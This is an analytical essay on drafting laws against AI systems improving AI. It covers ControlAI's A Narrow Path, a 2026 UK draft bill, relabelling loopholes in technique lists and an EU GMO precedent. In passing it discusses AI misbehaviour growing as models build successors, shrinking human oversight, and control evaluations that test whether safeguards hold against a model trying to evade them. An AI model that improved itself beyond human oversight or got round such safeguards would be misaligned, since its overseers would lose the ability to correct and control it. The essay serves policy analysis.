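# Listing Permitted Techniques or Defining Prohibited Conduct: How to Draft a Ban on AI Improving AI

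## What a ban on AI improving AI has to tell apart

A ban on AI improving AI is a proposed law that would forbid, or temporarily suspend, the use of AI systems to build, train or modify AI systems, including themselves, so that the result is more capable or cheaper to run. The campaign group ControlAI proposes such a ban in its plan *A Narrow Path*, and bills from 2026 pursue similar aims with different wording. Supporters are mostly concerned about recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each improved AI system helps to make the next improvement. But engineers have used software to improve AI models for many years in ways that hardly anyone wants to outlaw. The most familiar is hyperparameter tuning, an automated search for good training settings. A drafter therefore needs wording that forbids the loop but permits routine methods like this one, and can either list the techniques that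 stay legal or define the forbidden conduct by its features.

### How software already improves AI

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, together with a recipe for combining them with an input. Nobody writes the numbers by hand. Engineers start from random values, feed the model a batch of examples and compute the loss, a single figure for how wrong its outputs were. (A language model's outputs are predictions of the next fragment of text.) An algorithm then works out in which direction each parameter would have to move to lower the loss, and moves all of them a small step that way:

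$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the slope of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step many times. Language models then go through a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a high score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to write code and solve science problems, among other things.

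Some settings stay outside the process. If the learning rate is too large, the loss jumps about and may never settle; if it is too small, training wastes computing time. The batch size, the number of examples per step, also matters. Engineers have to fix these hyperparameters before training starts, and the only sure way to judge a combination is to train a model with it. Hyperparameter tuning hands that trial and error to a program, which looks for

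$$\lambda^{*} = \arg\min_{\lambda} \; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(\lambda)\big)$$

that is, for the settings λ whose trained model θ(λ) has the lowest loss on examples that the engineers held back from training. The crudest method tries every combination on a grid. Bayesian search is thriftier. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the loss of untried settings along with the uncertainty of each prediction, and runs the next trial where an improvement looks most promising.

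Neural architecture search does something similar for the network's structure, meaning the number, types and arrangement of its layers. People usually supply a menu of building blocks, and the program looks for good combinations. With six candidate blocks for each of 20 positions, there are 6²⁰ possible networks, about 3.7 quadrillion, so the program needs a way to choose which ones to try. It may use a second neural network that learns to propose better designs, or an evolutionary procedure that mutates the best designs found so far. The whole family of techniques is called AutoML, short for automated machine learning, and also includes tasks such as choosing a type of model for a given dataset.

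On a literal reading, all of this is AI improving AI. A Bayesian search program learns from data and selects what to try next, and an architecture search guided by a neural network is one AI system designing another. A grid search is not intelligent, but it is still automated optimization that produces a better AI model, and so is the training step in the first formula. A clause against "automated improvement of AI systems" would, as worded, forbid training itself. The tuned model usually plays no part in the next round of tuning, so no loop forms, but the phrase "AI improving AI" isn't limited to loops.

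### How much of the work laboratories now hand to AI

Tuning and architecture search automate narrow steps. Since 2025 the leading laboratories have handed over much broader work, mainly to coding agents, which are language models that write code, run it, read the result and try again without human input between steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject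 to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, as of mid-August, agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total. An hour of agent running time is worth less than an hour of a researcher's time, though. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight human hours involved at least one human intervention, and people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

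Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes the measure closest to what a ban would need, which tracks how much AI research and development AI itself performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the first results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August Claude "led" about 26% of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, and did none fully autonomously. The sample is respectable, at about 15,000 tasks from internal records, but Claude models did the rating.

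METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a compatible estimate from outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that METR found Anthropic improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's own help was much of the reason. Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

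People still mainly contribute judgment about which direction to take, and the evidence on how long that will last is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a detour, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude judge that knew the outcome rated the best model's suggestion above the human's in 64% of cases. On another 127 moments, where the human's move had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

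Whether any of this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Anthropic uses the term only for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. A looser definition covers any loop in which each improved system helps to make the next improvement. The laboratories already run such a loop, with people taking part. If a statute used the phrase without defining it, a court would have to choose between these definitions, and its choice would decide whether the law banned current practice or only some future practice.

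### Why some people want limits

Many AI safety experts fear that alignment, the effort to make AI models follow human intentions, would fall behind if AI drove rapid gains in everything else. Fortune (2026) describes the worry that this could lead to an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems outrun humanity's ability to control them. Anthropic describes one way this could happen, in which the rare misbehavior of today's models becomes more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. Meanwhile, people see less of the work, and human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

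The same laboratories also make arguments on the other side. OpenAI points out that an automated researcher can also research safety. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of a slowdown, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. It adds that the terms of a credible pause have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

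People who agree on the danger may still want different laws. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A law that kept the last three words would let a laboratory go on using AI to improve AI as long as somebody supervised, while a law that dropped them would require it to stop. Much of the disagreement over drafting is about how much of that qualifier to keep and what would count as oversight.

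### Two ways to write the ban

A drafter who prefers lists might write:

> No person may use an AI system to improve an AI system, except by hyperparameter tuning, neural architecture search or another technique named in the Schedule.

The words after "except" are a technique exemption, a clause that takes named practices out of a wider ban. A drafter who prefers to describe the conduct might write:

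> No person may operate an AI system that changes AI systems, including itself, to make them more capable, unless a human decides on each change.

This is a functional definition, which depends on what the system does, how it runs or what it leads to, rather than on the name of the technique. The sample uses an autonomy test, which measures how far the improvement proceeds without human decisions. A search test would measure how open-ended the set of possible changes is, and a gain test would measure how much the activity improves AI or speeds up further improvement.

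Either clause can be over-inclusive, catching conduct that its makers did not mean to catch, or under-inclusive, missing conduct that they did mean to catch. The list clause is over-inclusive as soon as somebody invents a harmless technique that the Schedule doesn't name. It is under-inclusive if a laboratory lets an agent redesign a network from scratch and files the work under "neural architecture search". The functional clause is over-inclusive because it covers a phone keyboard that adapts to its owner's typing, which changes an AI system with no human decision on each change. It is arguably under-inclusive too, because an engineer could comply by clicking "approve" a thousand times a day without reading.

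A rule that covers too little is a bigger problem when people can easily move to what it leaves out, as they can in AI research. In August 2026 OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to higher-security environments. Over the following week, computing time for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while time for other classes rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction covered only Astra, so this shift was allowed, and researchers took about a week to find other uses for the chips. Companies would presumably respond to a statutory ban in the same way, with stronger motives.

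Part of this choice is what legal theory calls the choice between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when the content of the law is decided. A lawmaker decides the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometers an hour, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. Rules typically take more work to write, because the lawmaker needs the answers in advance. Standards tend to take more work to use, because people must guess what a court would say and the court must then work it out. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires of them.

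Suppose, as a rough model, that writing the rule costs R more than writing the standard, and that each application of the standard costs s more than an application of the rule. The rule is then cheaper over n applications if n × s is greater than R. If the lawmaker must rewrite the rule k times because the technology changes, and each rewrite costs as much as the first draft, n × s must be greater than (k + 1) × R. Tuning runs are very numerous and similar, which favors settling their status once, in advance, with a rule. Research agents are newer, differ between laboratories and change within months, so k is large for them and a standard looks better, at least on cost.

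Choosing a list or a functional definition does not, however, determine whether a ban works as a rule or a standard. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) treats how precise a law is and when it is made precise as separate questions. "No AI system may modify another for more than 24 hours without human approval" is a functional definition and also a fairly precise rule. An exemption for "customary AutoML methods" is a list entry, but someone would have to decide later what was customary. A drafter who has chosen between listing and defining therefore still has to choose how much to settle in advance.

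### Six test activities

We can tell how well a clause separates permitted from prohibited work only by applying it to cases. The six cases below range from routine tuning to research in which people are only occasionally involved.

- (A) Bayesian search over learning rate and batch size. An engineer sets a range for each and a budget of 50 trial runs, then goes home. The program chooses every trial in light of the earlier ones. In the morning the engineer takes the best pair of values and starts the full training run.

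- (B) Architecture search in a fixed menu of blocks. Engineers define six block types and 20 positions. A small neural network proposes combinations, and the program trains each one briefly, scores it for accuracy and speed, and returns the winner. It may try thousands of designs that nobody looks at, but it cannot add a seventh block.

- (C) A model that writes and grades training data for its successor. A language model composes exercises with worked solutions, a second copy grades them, and a program discards the poor ones. Engineers write the instructions for both copies, read a small sample of the output and train the next version of the model on the rest. The training algorithm stays the same.

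- (D) A coding assistant that writes training code for an engineer to review. The engineer asks for a change, say a faster way of loading data, reads the proposal line by line, corrects it and adds it to the codebase. The assistant has more room than the program in (B), since code can express any change at all, and less independence. Human review has its limits: Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, bugs that had got past its engineers.

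- (E) A coding agent that rewrites training algorithms and gets an automatic score. The agent receives a complete training program and may alter any part of it, including the learning algorithm. It edits, runs, reads the score and keeps whatever raises it. A person chose the score and sees the final version. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a small exercise of this type, to speed up the training code of a small AI model without failing correctness checks. The average speedup went from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how much slack the starting code has and does not carry over to real training runs. A public benchmark, PostTrainBench, asks agents to improve a model whose parameters anyone can download, with ten hours on a single chip. Clark, in *Import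 AI 468*, reports a top score of 44.7%, from a system by the startup Intology, against 9.9% for the Claude model of September 2025 and a human baseline of 51.1%.

- (F) A team of agents that proposes, runs and merges experiments, with a human approving milestones. The agents share a codebase and their findings, and add what works to the training recipe of a more capable model. Every two weeks a person reads a report and lets the project continue or stops it. Between reports the agents may make hundreds of changes. The nearest published case is a project of April 2026 in which Anthropic set Claude agents a safety problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, in about a week. The agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative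 hours and for roughly $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of production scale.

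## How ControlAI's A Narrow Path words its ban

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) is ControlAI's three-phase plan for preventing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Phase 0 consists of laws and institutions for countries to adopt immediately, which ControlAI expects to hold off superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions, so that rivalry between states does not undo the national laws. Phase 2 covers the science of building powerful AI that stays under human control. The ban on AI improving AI is one of four safety conditions in Phase 0. The other three concern AIs that can break out of their environment, "unbounded" AIs, and AIs that reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

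### The condition and the policy behind it

The condition reads "No AIs improving AIs". Taken literally, it could cover all six test activities, even the overnight tuning run in (A). The policy that enforces it is narrower, barring AIs from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs", as quoted in *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024). A definition and a few examples narrow the policy further.

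The key term in the definition is "found systems", which one of the plan's authors explained in the comments on the launch post of *A Narrow Path*. The policy applies to AI systems found through mathematical optimization, not to AIs or other code that humans wrote. "Found" is a fair description of training, since an algorithm searches for the parameters. A chess program that learned to judge positions from a million games is a found system, even if it plays the same moves as a program whose rules for judging positions were written by a programmer. Size and ability make no difference, so a spam filter with a few thousand trained parameters is as much a found system as ChatGPT.

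*A Narrow Path* leaves some doubt about whether the "found system" must be the AI that does the improving or the AI being improved. The first reading makes more sense because only it spares ordinary training, in which code that people wrote adjusts the model's parameters. Under the second reading, every training run would involve a found system, so the definition would exclude almost nothing.

The examples show which roles are small enough to be legal and what is clearly prohibited. An AI may write "trivial functions", and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot may correct typos, but a language model may not train itself by optimizing its own parameters. Applying the policy therefore means asking whether optimization produced the AI doing the work, whether the work is research or development that improves AI, and whether the AI's part in it is major.

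*A Narrow Path* uses a functional definition with illustrative exemptions, so it borrows from both styles of drafting. The ban depends on what an AI contributes, whatever the technique, and so do the exemptions. Typo correction is legal because the AI contributes so little, and a court would presumably treat any equally slight contribution the same way, so a harmless new technique would not need its own entry. The Schedule in the sample clause above would instead make neural architecture search legal by name, however large the AI's part in it.

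But the examples help only with cases that resemble them. The policy forbids a major role and allows a trivial one, and much of what coding assistants do falls in between. A laboratory's lawyers would argue that everything short of "major" is legal, since the prohibition uses that word. A regulator could answer that courts often interpret a vague word using the examples beside it. Both permitted examples are tiny, which suggests that "major" means little more than "not trivial". Both readings are defensible, and they would lead to very different laws.

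The plan's stated aims don't settle the matter either. One aim, as the critique quotes it, is that feedback loops of AIs improving AIs should "remain slow and supervisable, understandable and manageable by humans". A slow, supervised loop is compatible with that aim, but the four-word condition rules out any loop. The other aim is to stop a "motivated actor" from using AI to break through limits on AI development. "Major" is a poor measure of speed or supervision, since an AI assistant can write most of a program while an engineer watches every line, and an unsupervised agent can make one small change to a learning algorithm that speeds up all later work.

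### The argument over "major"

The critique dates from October 6, 2024, the day before the launch post, and its author held the view only "semi-weakly". The critic's main objection was that the boundary between major and minor contributions would be either far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful. The critic thought the policy should allow an AI to write trivial functions, such as a hyperparameter search for wandb, a common tool for tracking training runs. Programmers also often edit a function that an assistant has drafted and that they could have written more slowly themselves. It is unclear how much faster the assistant has to make them before its contribution becomes major. Laboratories would have a strong incentive to push at this boundary because the rule interferes with their main business.

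The critic also doubted the aims, arguing that the likelihood of an accidental intelligence explosion remains controversial and that other measures would deal better with malicious actors. The critic preferred a simpler plan centered on control evaluations, which test whether safeguards work even when a model tries to get around them.

Under the launch post, one of the plan's authors asked a critic whether the criterion still looked too onerous after reading the Phase 0 policy. The author wrote that the definition of found systems confines the policy to "a very small subset of all AI activities" and exempts most harmless programs. The critic asked whether the definition wouldn't cover nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, since gradient descent finds their weights, and said that if so, the policy was "still fairly onerous".

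The critic is right about the text. Every current language model is a found system, and so is every coding assistant built on one. ControlAI's reply is accurate about software in general, most of which people wrote, such as payroll programs and web browsers. But a ban on AI improving AI would hardly have affected such programs anyway, so exempting them does little to narrow it. The remark about a small subset of AI activities may well be true, because most people use ChatGPT for things like drafting emails. But the words "improving AIs" exempt those uses, not the definition of found systems.

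The definition usefully keeps hand-written optimizers out of the ban, including the training algorithm itself and a plain grid search, a benefit neither side mentioned. But it also separates similar cases in odd ways. In activity (B), a small neural network proposes combinations of building blocks. Optimization produced that network, so it is a found system, and it arguably has a major role. If engineers replaced it with an evolutionary procedure they wrote themselves, the ban would no longer cover the search, even though the menu of blocks would be the same and the winning design might be too. Covering the network is strange if the worry is about powerful systems that nobody understands, because this network only picks from six block types.

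The definition doesn't resolve the critic's first complaint, which was about the word "major". Two years of further automation have made the problem easier to see. Claude, for instance, now writes most of Anthropic's new code. If a regulator judged each function separately, many would pass as trivial and Anthropic could argue that it complied, but Claude's role would clearly be major if the regulator counted them together. The policy, as quoted, has no rule about whether to add up contributions, so the word "major" can make the ban too weak or too strict, much as the critic predicted.

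Still, the critic overstated the case a little, because the word "major" does decide some cases. Claude already leads about a quarter of the work that Anthropic measured, and leading is a major role on any reading. So is the role of the agent in (E), which rewrites a learning algorithm. But Claude took part without leading in around two thirds of the measured work, and the policy gives no clear answer for that share.

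*Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025), written for a hackathon run by the research organization Apart Research, also found the plan's definitions vague. It began by correcting them, reviewed all six policies, and concluded that the ones on AI capabilities lacked technical soundness. Another commenter on the launch post objected that regulating and monitoring large data centers does not easily block progress in algorithms, a problem that better wording would not solve. An inspector who counts chips cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the training code that runs on them.

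### Tuning and coding assistance under the policy

Read literally, the policy could apply to activity (A), the Bayesian search over learning rate and batch size. The policy does not apply to written systems, and engineers wrote the search program, but the program picks each new trial by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. Fitting is mathematical optimization, so the program contains a small found system. A grid search contains no found system, so an engineer could change the legal status of a tuning run by choosing another option in the same tool, which ControlAI surely did not intend.

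If the search does count as a found system, we must still decide whether its role is major. The critic's remark about hyperparameter search doesn't help decide this, because it was about an assistant that writes a search function, while (A) is about a program that runs one. A ten-line search function may be trivial to write and still launch thousands of training runs.

The coding assistant in activity (D) is clearly a found system. Whether it is "improving AIs" is less certain, since faster data loading makes training cheaper but barely changes the trained model. Even if it is, the outcome again depends on how one measures the assistant's role, and there are at least four plausible ways to do that.

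| What makes a role major | (A) Bayesian search | (D) Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work | Major: the program chooses all 50 trials | Major: the assistant drafts most of the change |
| Time saved | Probably minor: an engineer could set up a grid instead | Unclear: this is the critic's question about speed |
| Effect on the model | Possibly major: a bad learning rate can ruin a training run | Minor: the model is much the same, but training is cheaper |
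| Who decides | Minor: the engineer sets the ranges and the budget | Minor: the engineer accepts or rejects every line |

Both activities are probably legal under the policy. ControlAI meant to leave innocuous work alone, and these are among the most innocuous kinds of AI development. But the policy mentions neither activity, so an engineer couldn't be sure from the text. Both are clearly legal only under the last measure, and ControlAI's later drafting relies on something close to it.

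### The UK bill of 2026

ControlAI has since drafted a law against superintelligence for the United Kingdom, with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on September 8, 2026, under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets ordinary MPs briefly argue for legislation of their own. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) also reports that ControlAI wrote the bill and Sobel introduced it. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, covered it for TIME together with a similar effort in the United States.

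The bill is unlikely to become law. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it, but the government declined. Bills of this type rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not rule out narrower measures on national security risks. The bill is still the best evidence of how ControlAI now thinks such a ban should be worded.

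ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* bans the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, so the central prohibition is no longer about AI improving AI. The bill defines superintelligence by its effects. A system qualifies if its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain public bodies, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, lets it seriously damage national security. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a nearly identical definition from the bill that Sobel introduced.

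In 2026, ControlAI advised on an amendment that would let the government order data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. The amendment takes a similar approach. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as systems that can, among other things, "autonomously compromise national security" and "escape human oversight". Neither definition mentions self-improvement, although Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be "capable of improving itself".

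A definition by effects gives developers little guidance in advance, because nobody can be sure that a model could make the police ineffective until the model exists, and by then the ban has failed. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds of precursor. Precursor resources are inputs such as computing power. Precursor skills are dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or manipulating people. Precursor accelerants are scientific or technical objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The only accelerant the draft names is "automated AI research and development".

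This is where the old condition returns, in new words. The draft defines automated AI research and development as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out such research to a substantial extent. A list then gives six groups of activities that this includes, among them choosing research hypotheses, training and optimizing AI systems, generating training data, designing reward mechanisms and designing specialized chips. An AI system acts with material autonomy if it meets two conditions together:

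- it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and
- no person has specified or approved these "in advance of each material stage of direction or design".

ControlAI kept the functional style but replaced nearly everything else. Its draft drops the term "found system" and defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behavior in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. The definition now depends on how a system behaves rather than how it came about. Language models fall under both the old and new definitions. It remains unclear whether Bayesian search does, because its developers specified the exact rule for choosing trials but not the choices themselves. The draft also drops the phrase "major role" and replaces the examples of permitted work with a list of what the definition includes.

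Even so, activities (A) and (D) are more clearly legal than under *A Narrow Path*. The tuning in (A) is a form of optimizing an AI system, which is on the list, but the engineer specified the two settings, their ranges and the number of trials before the program started. In (D), the engineer asked for the change and approves it before it goes into the codebase. Neither activity meets the second condition for material autonomy, so it doesn't matter how much of the work the software did.

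Under *A Narrow Path*, a laboratory whose AI did most of the research would have had trouble denying that the AI played a major role. The draft bill would let AI do nearly all the work as long as a person approved the objectives, designs and methods before each material stage. How strict that condition is depends largely on how long a stage is, but the draft doesn't define "material stage". It does define a "material" improvement in a precursor skill as one that an expert would consider meaningful, but only for the section on skills. The critic who objected to "major" in 2024 could make the same objection to "material".

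The draft has another weakness that *A Narrow Path* did not have. It defines an accelerant as an objective, but the offense is intentionally engaging in "activities falling within the description" of an accelerant, so it is not always clear which activities count. Building an agent that can do AI research on its own presumably would, since the builder is pursuing that objective. It is less clear that running a finished agent to improve a model would count, which is a considerable gap in a law meant to stop AI from improving AI. A prosecutor could argue that whoever runs the agent is enabling it to do research, and a defense lawyer could answer that someone else had already achieved the objective.

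The draft is unfinished in places. The definition of material autonomy refers to its own subsection when it should clearly refer to the previous one. None of the prohibition on accelerants can take effect until the Home Secretary makes regulations. These must specify automated AI research as an accelerant, but the draft sets no deadline for them.

Loose wording matters more in this draft than in a campaign plan because the penalties are severe. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in favor of the accused, so loose wording would make the ban narrower in practice than ControlAI intends. Engineers may also give up work that the draft allows because they fear a life sentence.

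## How a list of permitted techniques works and ages

The list clause from the first section bans any use of an AI system to improve an AI system, except for the techniques named in a Schedule. The Schedule exempts hyperparameter tuning, neural architecture search and whatever else the drafter names. The unwritten default is therefore that a technique the Schedule doesn't name is illegal, even if nobody had thought of it when the law passed.

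Lists are attractive mainly because they settle common cases in advance. An engineer planning the overnight tuning run in (A) can find "hyperparameter tuning" in the Schedule and start the run, without asking how autonomous the search program is or how much the model will improve. A list also lets the drafter write a broad ban without outlawing ordinary work. The permitted examples in *A Narrow Path*, such as correcting typos, serve a similar purpose, although they describe small contributions rather than techniques.

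### How the list goes out of date

When a legislature passes the list, its drafters can compare each entry with what engineers do at the time, but the text stays the same as engineering practice changes.

Some new techniques are harmless. Suppose in 2028 engineers start using a small model that spots faulty chips during a training run and moves the work elsewhere. Because the technique makes training cheaper, it is illegal until somebody adds it to the Schedule.

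Other changes happen under names already on the list. If the engineers in (B) let a language model invent new block types and still call the work architecture search, the exemption arguably expands to cover that too. A list can therefore become both more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive without any amendment.

These errors probably don't get corrected at the same rate. A laboratory that cannot use a harmless technique will complain and ask for a new entry, but one that benefits from the broad meaning of an old entry has no reason to mention it. Unless something counters this, a list tends to gain entries and rarely loses any.

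A list of prohibited techniques has the opposite default, because it allows everything it doesn't name. It might forbid using an AI system to rewrite a training algorithm or to write training data for its successor. The chip-monitoring model would be legal from the start, which is the right result, but so would a dangerous technique that the drafter did not foresee. Prohibited lists also discourage disclosure. A laboratory could start using a new technique without telling anyone, and it would be in its interest to keep quiet, whereas under a permitted list it would first have to describe the technique to someone who can change the list.

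Which default is better depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose that a new technique is dangerous with probability q. Let D be the harm from leaving a dangerous technique legal until lawmakers react, and C the cost of holding up a harmless one for the same length of time. Forbidding unnamed techniques is then the better default if

$$q D > (1 - q)\, C$$

If one new technique in a hundred is dangerous, D has to be more than 99 times C. People who expect an uncontrollable intelligence explosion put D far above that. People who see AI research mainly as a source of medicines and cheaper software would give C more weight. But the formula doesn't account for relabeling. A permitted list is only as strict as its loosest entry, so even someone with a very high estimate of D has to ask what else each name could be read to cover.

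### How far "hyperparameter" stretches

The usual definition of a hyperparameter is a setting that engineers fix before training. This restricts when they choose the value but not what the setting controls, so permitting hyperparameter tuning may be less safe than a drafter would expect, even though it looks like the safest entry to choose.

| Setting | Possible values | What a search over it decides |
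|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001 to 0.01 | How large each training step is |
| Number of layers | 12 to 96 | How large and deep the network is |
| Data mixture | Shares of web text, code and mathematics | What the model gets to learn from |
| Training algorithm | One of five standard algorithms, or a file of code | How the model learns |

The learning rate and the number of layers are standard examples of hyperparameters, but searching over the number of layers is also a simple form of architecture search. An engineer can therefore do some architecture search under the exemption for hyperparameter tuning, even if the Schedule doesn't list architecture search.

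The data mixture is a set of percentages, so a search program can tune it much as it tunes a learning rate. But changing the mixture can have a quite different effect. Raising the share of code from 5% to 40% may turn a model that is mediocre at programming into a good programmer, which matters if the ban is meant to stop AI from building better AI researchers.

The term "hyperparameter" can even cover the training algorithm itself. Many training programs let the engineer pick an algorithm from a short menu, and a tuning program can try each one. Some also accept a path to a file containing the engineer's own algorithm. The file is fixed before training, so it meets the definition even if no person wrote it. The agent in (E), which rewrites the learning algorithm, runs the program and reads the score, could therefore pass as a tuner of one hyperparameter with an enormous number of possible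 values. The formula for tuning in the first section fits (E) as well as (A), because it puts no restriction on λ.

This can all happen in good faith. Engineers move things into the settings file because that makes them easier to change, and each move slightly enlarges a legal exemption the engineers may never have read.

A drafter can try to define the word more precisely. An exemption for "the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training steps" is hard to abuse, but it leaves out dozens of equally routine settings, such as how strongly training discourages large parameters. Exempting only numerical settings doesn't help much, since the data mixture is numerical and an engineer can number a list of algorithms. Requiring people to write out the possible values beforehand would work better, but the exemption would then depend on how open the search is, which is a functional definition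 inside a list entry. A drafter who uses names alone has to choose between narrow ones that soon leave out harmless work and broad ones that let in stronger work.

### Closed lists, illustrative lists and the canons

How courts read a list depends first on whether it is closed or illustrative. A closed list contains every exception, while an illustrative list gives examples of a wider class. Drafters usually signal an illustrative list with "including", "such as" or "and similar methods".

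Courts in Britain, the United States and other common-law countries interpret both kinds of list using traditional presumptions, or canons. One of these, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, means that to express one thing is to exclude another. If the Schedule names hyperparameter tuning and neural architecture search but not automated selection of training data, a court will tend to infer that the legislature meant to leave data selection out. This inference is sensible for techniques that existed when the list was drafted, since the drafter could have named them, but weaker for later inventions, which nobody could have decided to omit. In a closed list the weaker inference makes little difference, because the general words of the ban cover the invention anyway.

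*Ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind") is a canon of interpretation that limits general words to things like the specific ones listed before them. A rule about "cars, motorcycles and other vehicles" probably covers vans but not aircraft, although an aircraft is a vehicle in some sense. A drafter could use the canon to keep an exemption up to date by writing "hyperparameter tuning, neural architecture search and other methods of automated optimization". A harmless new search method would then be legal without an amendment.

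A court has to decide which common feature defines the kind, and the canon offers little help in choosing one. Tuning and architecture search are both searches among options that people have laid out. On that description, (E) isn't of the same kind, because the agent writes its own options. But tuning and architecture search are also both automated trial and error guided by a score, and so is (E).

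Canons are also only presumptions, and other principles may conflict with them. Courts often read exceptions narrowly so that they don't defeat the general rule. But a narrow reading of this Schedule would mean more convictions. A laboratory charged over (E) would therefore ask for the benefit of the doubt that criminal courts usually give, and the prosecutor would rely on the purpose of the ban.

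The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on EU law, interprets a provision by looking at its wording, its context and the aims of the law it belongs to. The court used this method in a case about plants, which is the most instructive case on how an exemption for a technique ages.

### The mutagenesis exemption

Directive 2001/18, the EU's law on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment, has the same structure as the list clause, but it requires authorization where the clause would ban. It defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has changed "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Anyone who wants to release a GMO needs a risk assessment and an authorization, and must follow labeling and monitoring rules. The directive lists techniques that produce GMOs only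 as examples, stating that genetic modification occurs "at least" through them, so a new technique is covered by default.

An annex then exempts two techniques. One is the fusion of plant cells from organisms that could also exchange genes through traditional breeding. The other is mutagenesis, which means causing mutations. When lawmakers wrote the exemption, breeders typically exposed seeds or plants to radiation or chemicals and kept the few useful offspring. The only condition is that the method doesn't use recombinant nucleic acid molecules (roughly, genetic material joined in a laboratory) or GMOs made in other ways.

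*GMO directive* (Krinke, 2018), written for Inf'OGM, a French group critical of GMOs, traces how mutagenesis came to be exempted by name. The European Commission's first proposal, from 1988, excluded techniques with "an excellent safety record" but named none of them. The EU's Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, found the definition of a GMO too vague and suggested naming mutagenesis and other processes as exclusions. The governments' representatives in the Council then put mutagenesis on a list of exempt techniques and, in the same draft, added a recital (an explanatory statement in the preamble) that the law should not apply to certain techniques with conventional uses and a long safety record. They gave no reasons. The 1990 law contained both the named exemption and the recital, and the 2001 directive kept them.

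The drafters began with a functional criterion, found it too vague, and named a technique in the operative text instead. The recital still contained something close to the old criterion. Nobody had said how it related to the operative text, though this hardly mattered for about 25 years.

The scope of the mutagenesis exemption began to matter with gene editing. Gene editing lets a breeder change DNA at a chosen place, whereas radiation and chemicals cause mutations at random. Part of the industry argued that it was a form of mutagenesis, and therefore exempt, because the result is a mutation. In 2015 the farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other associations challenged France's version of the exemption before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. That court then asked the Court of Justice what the exemption covered.

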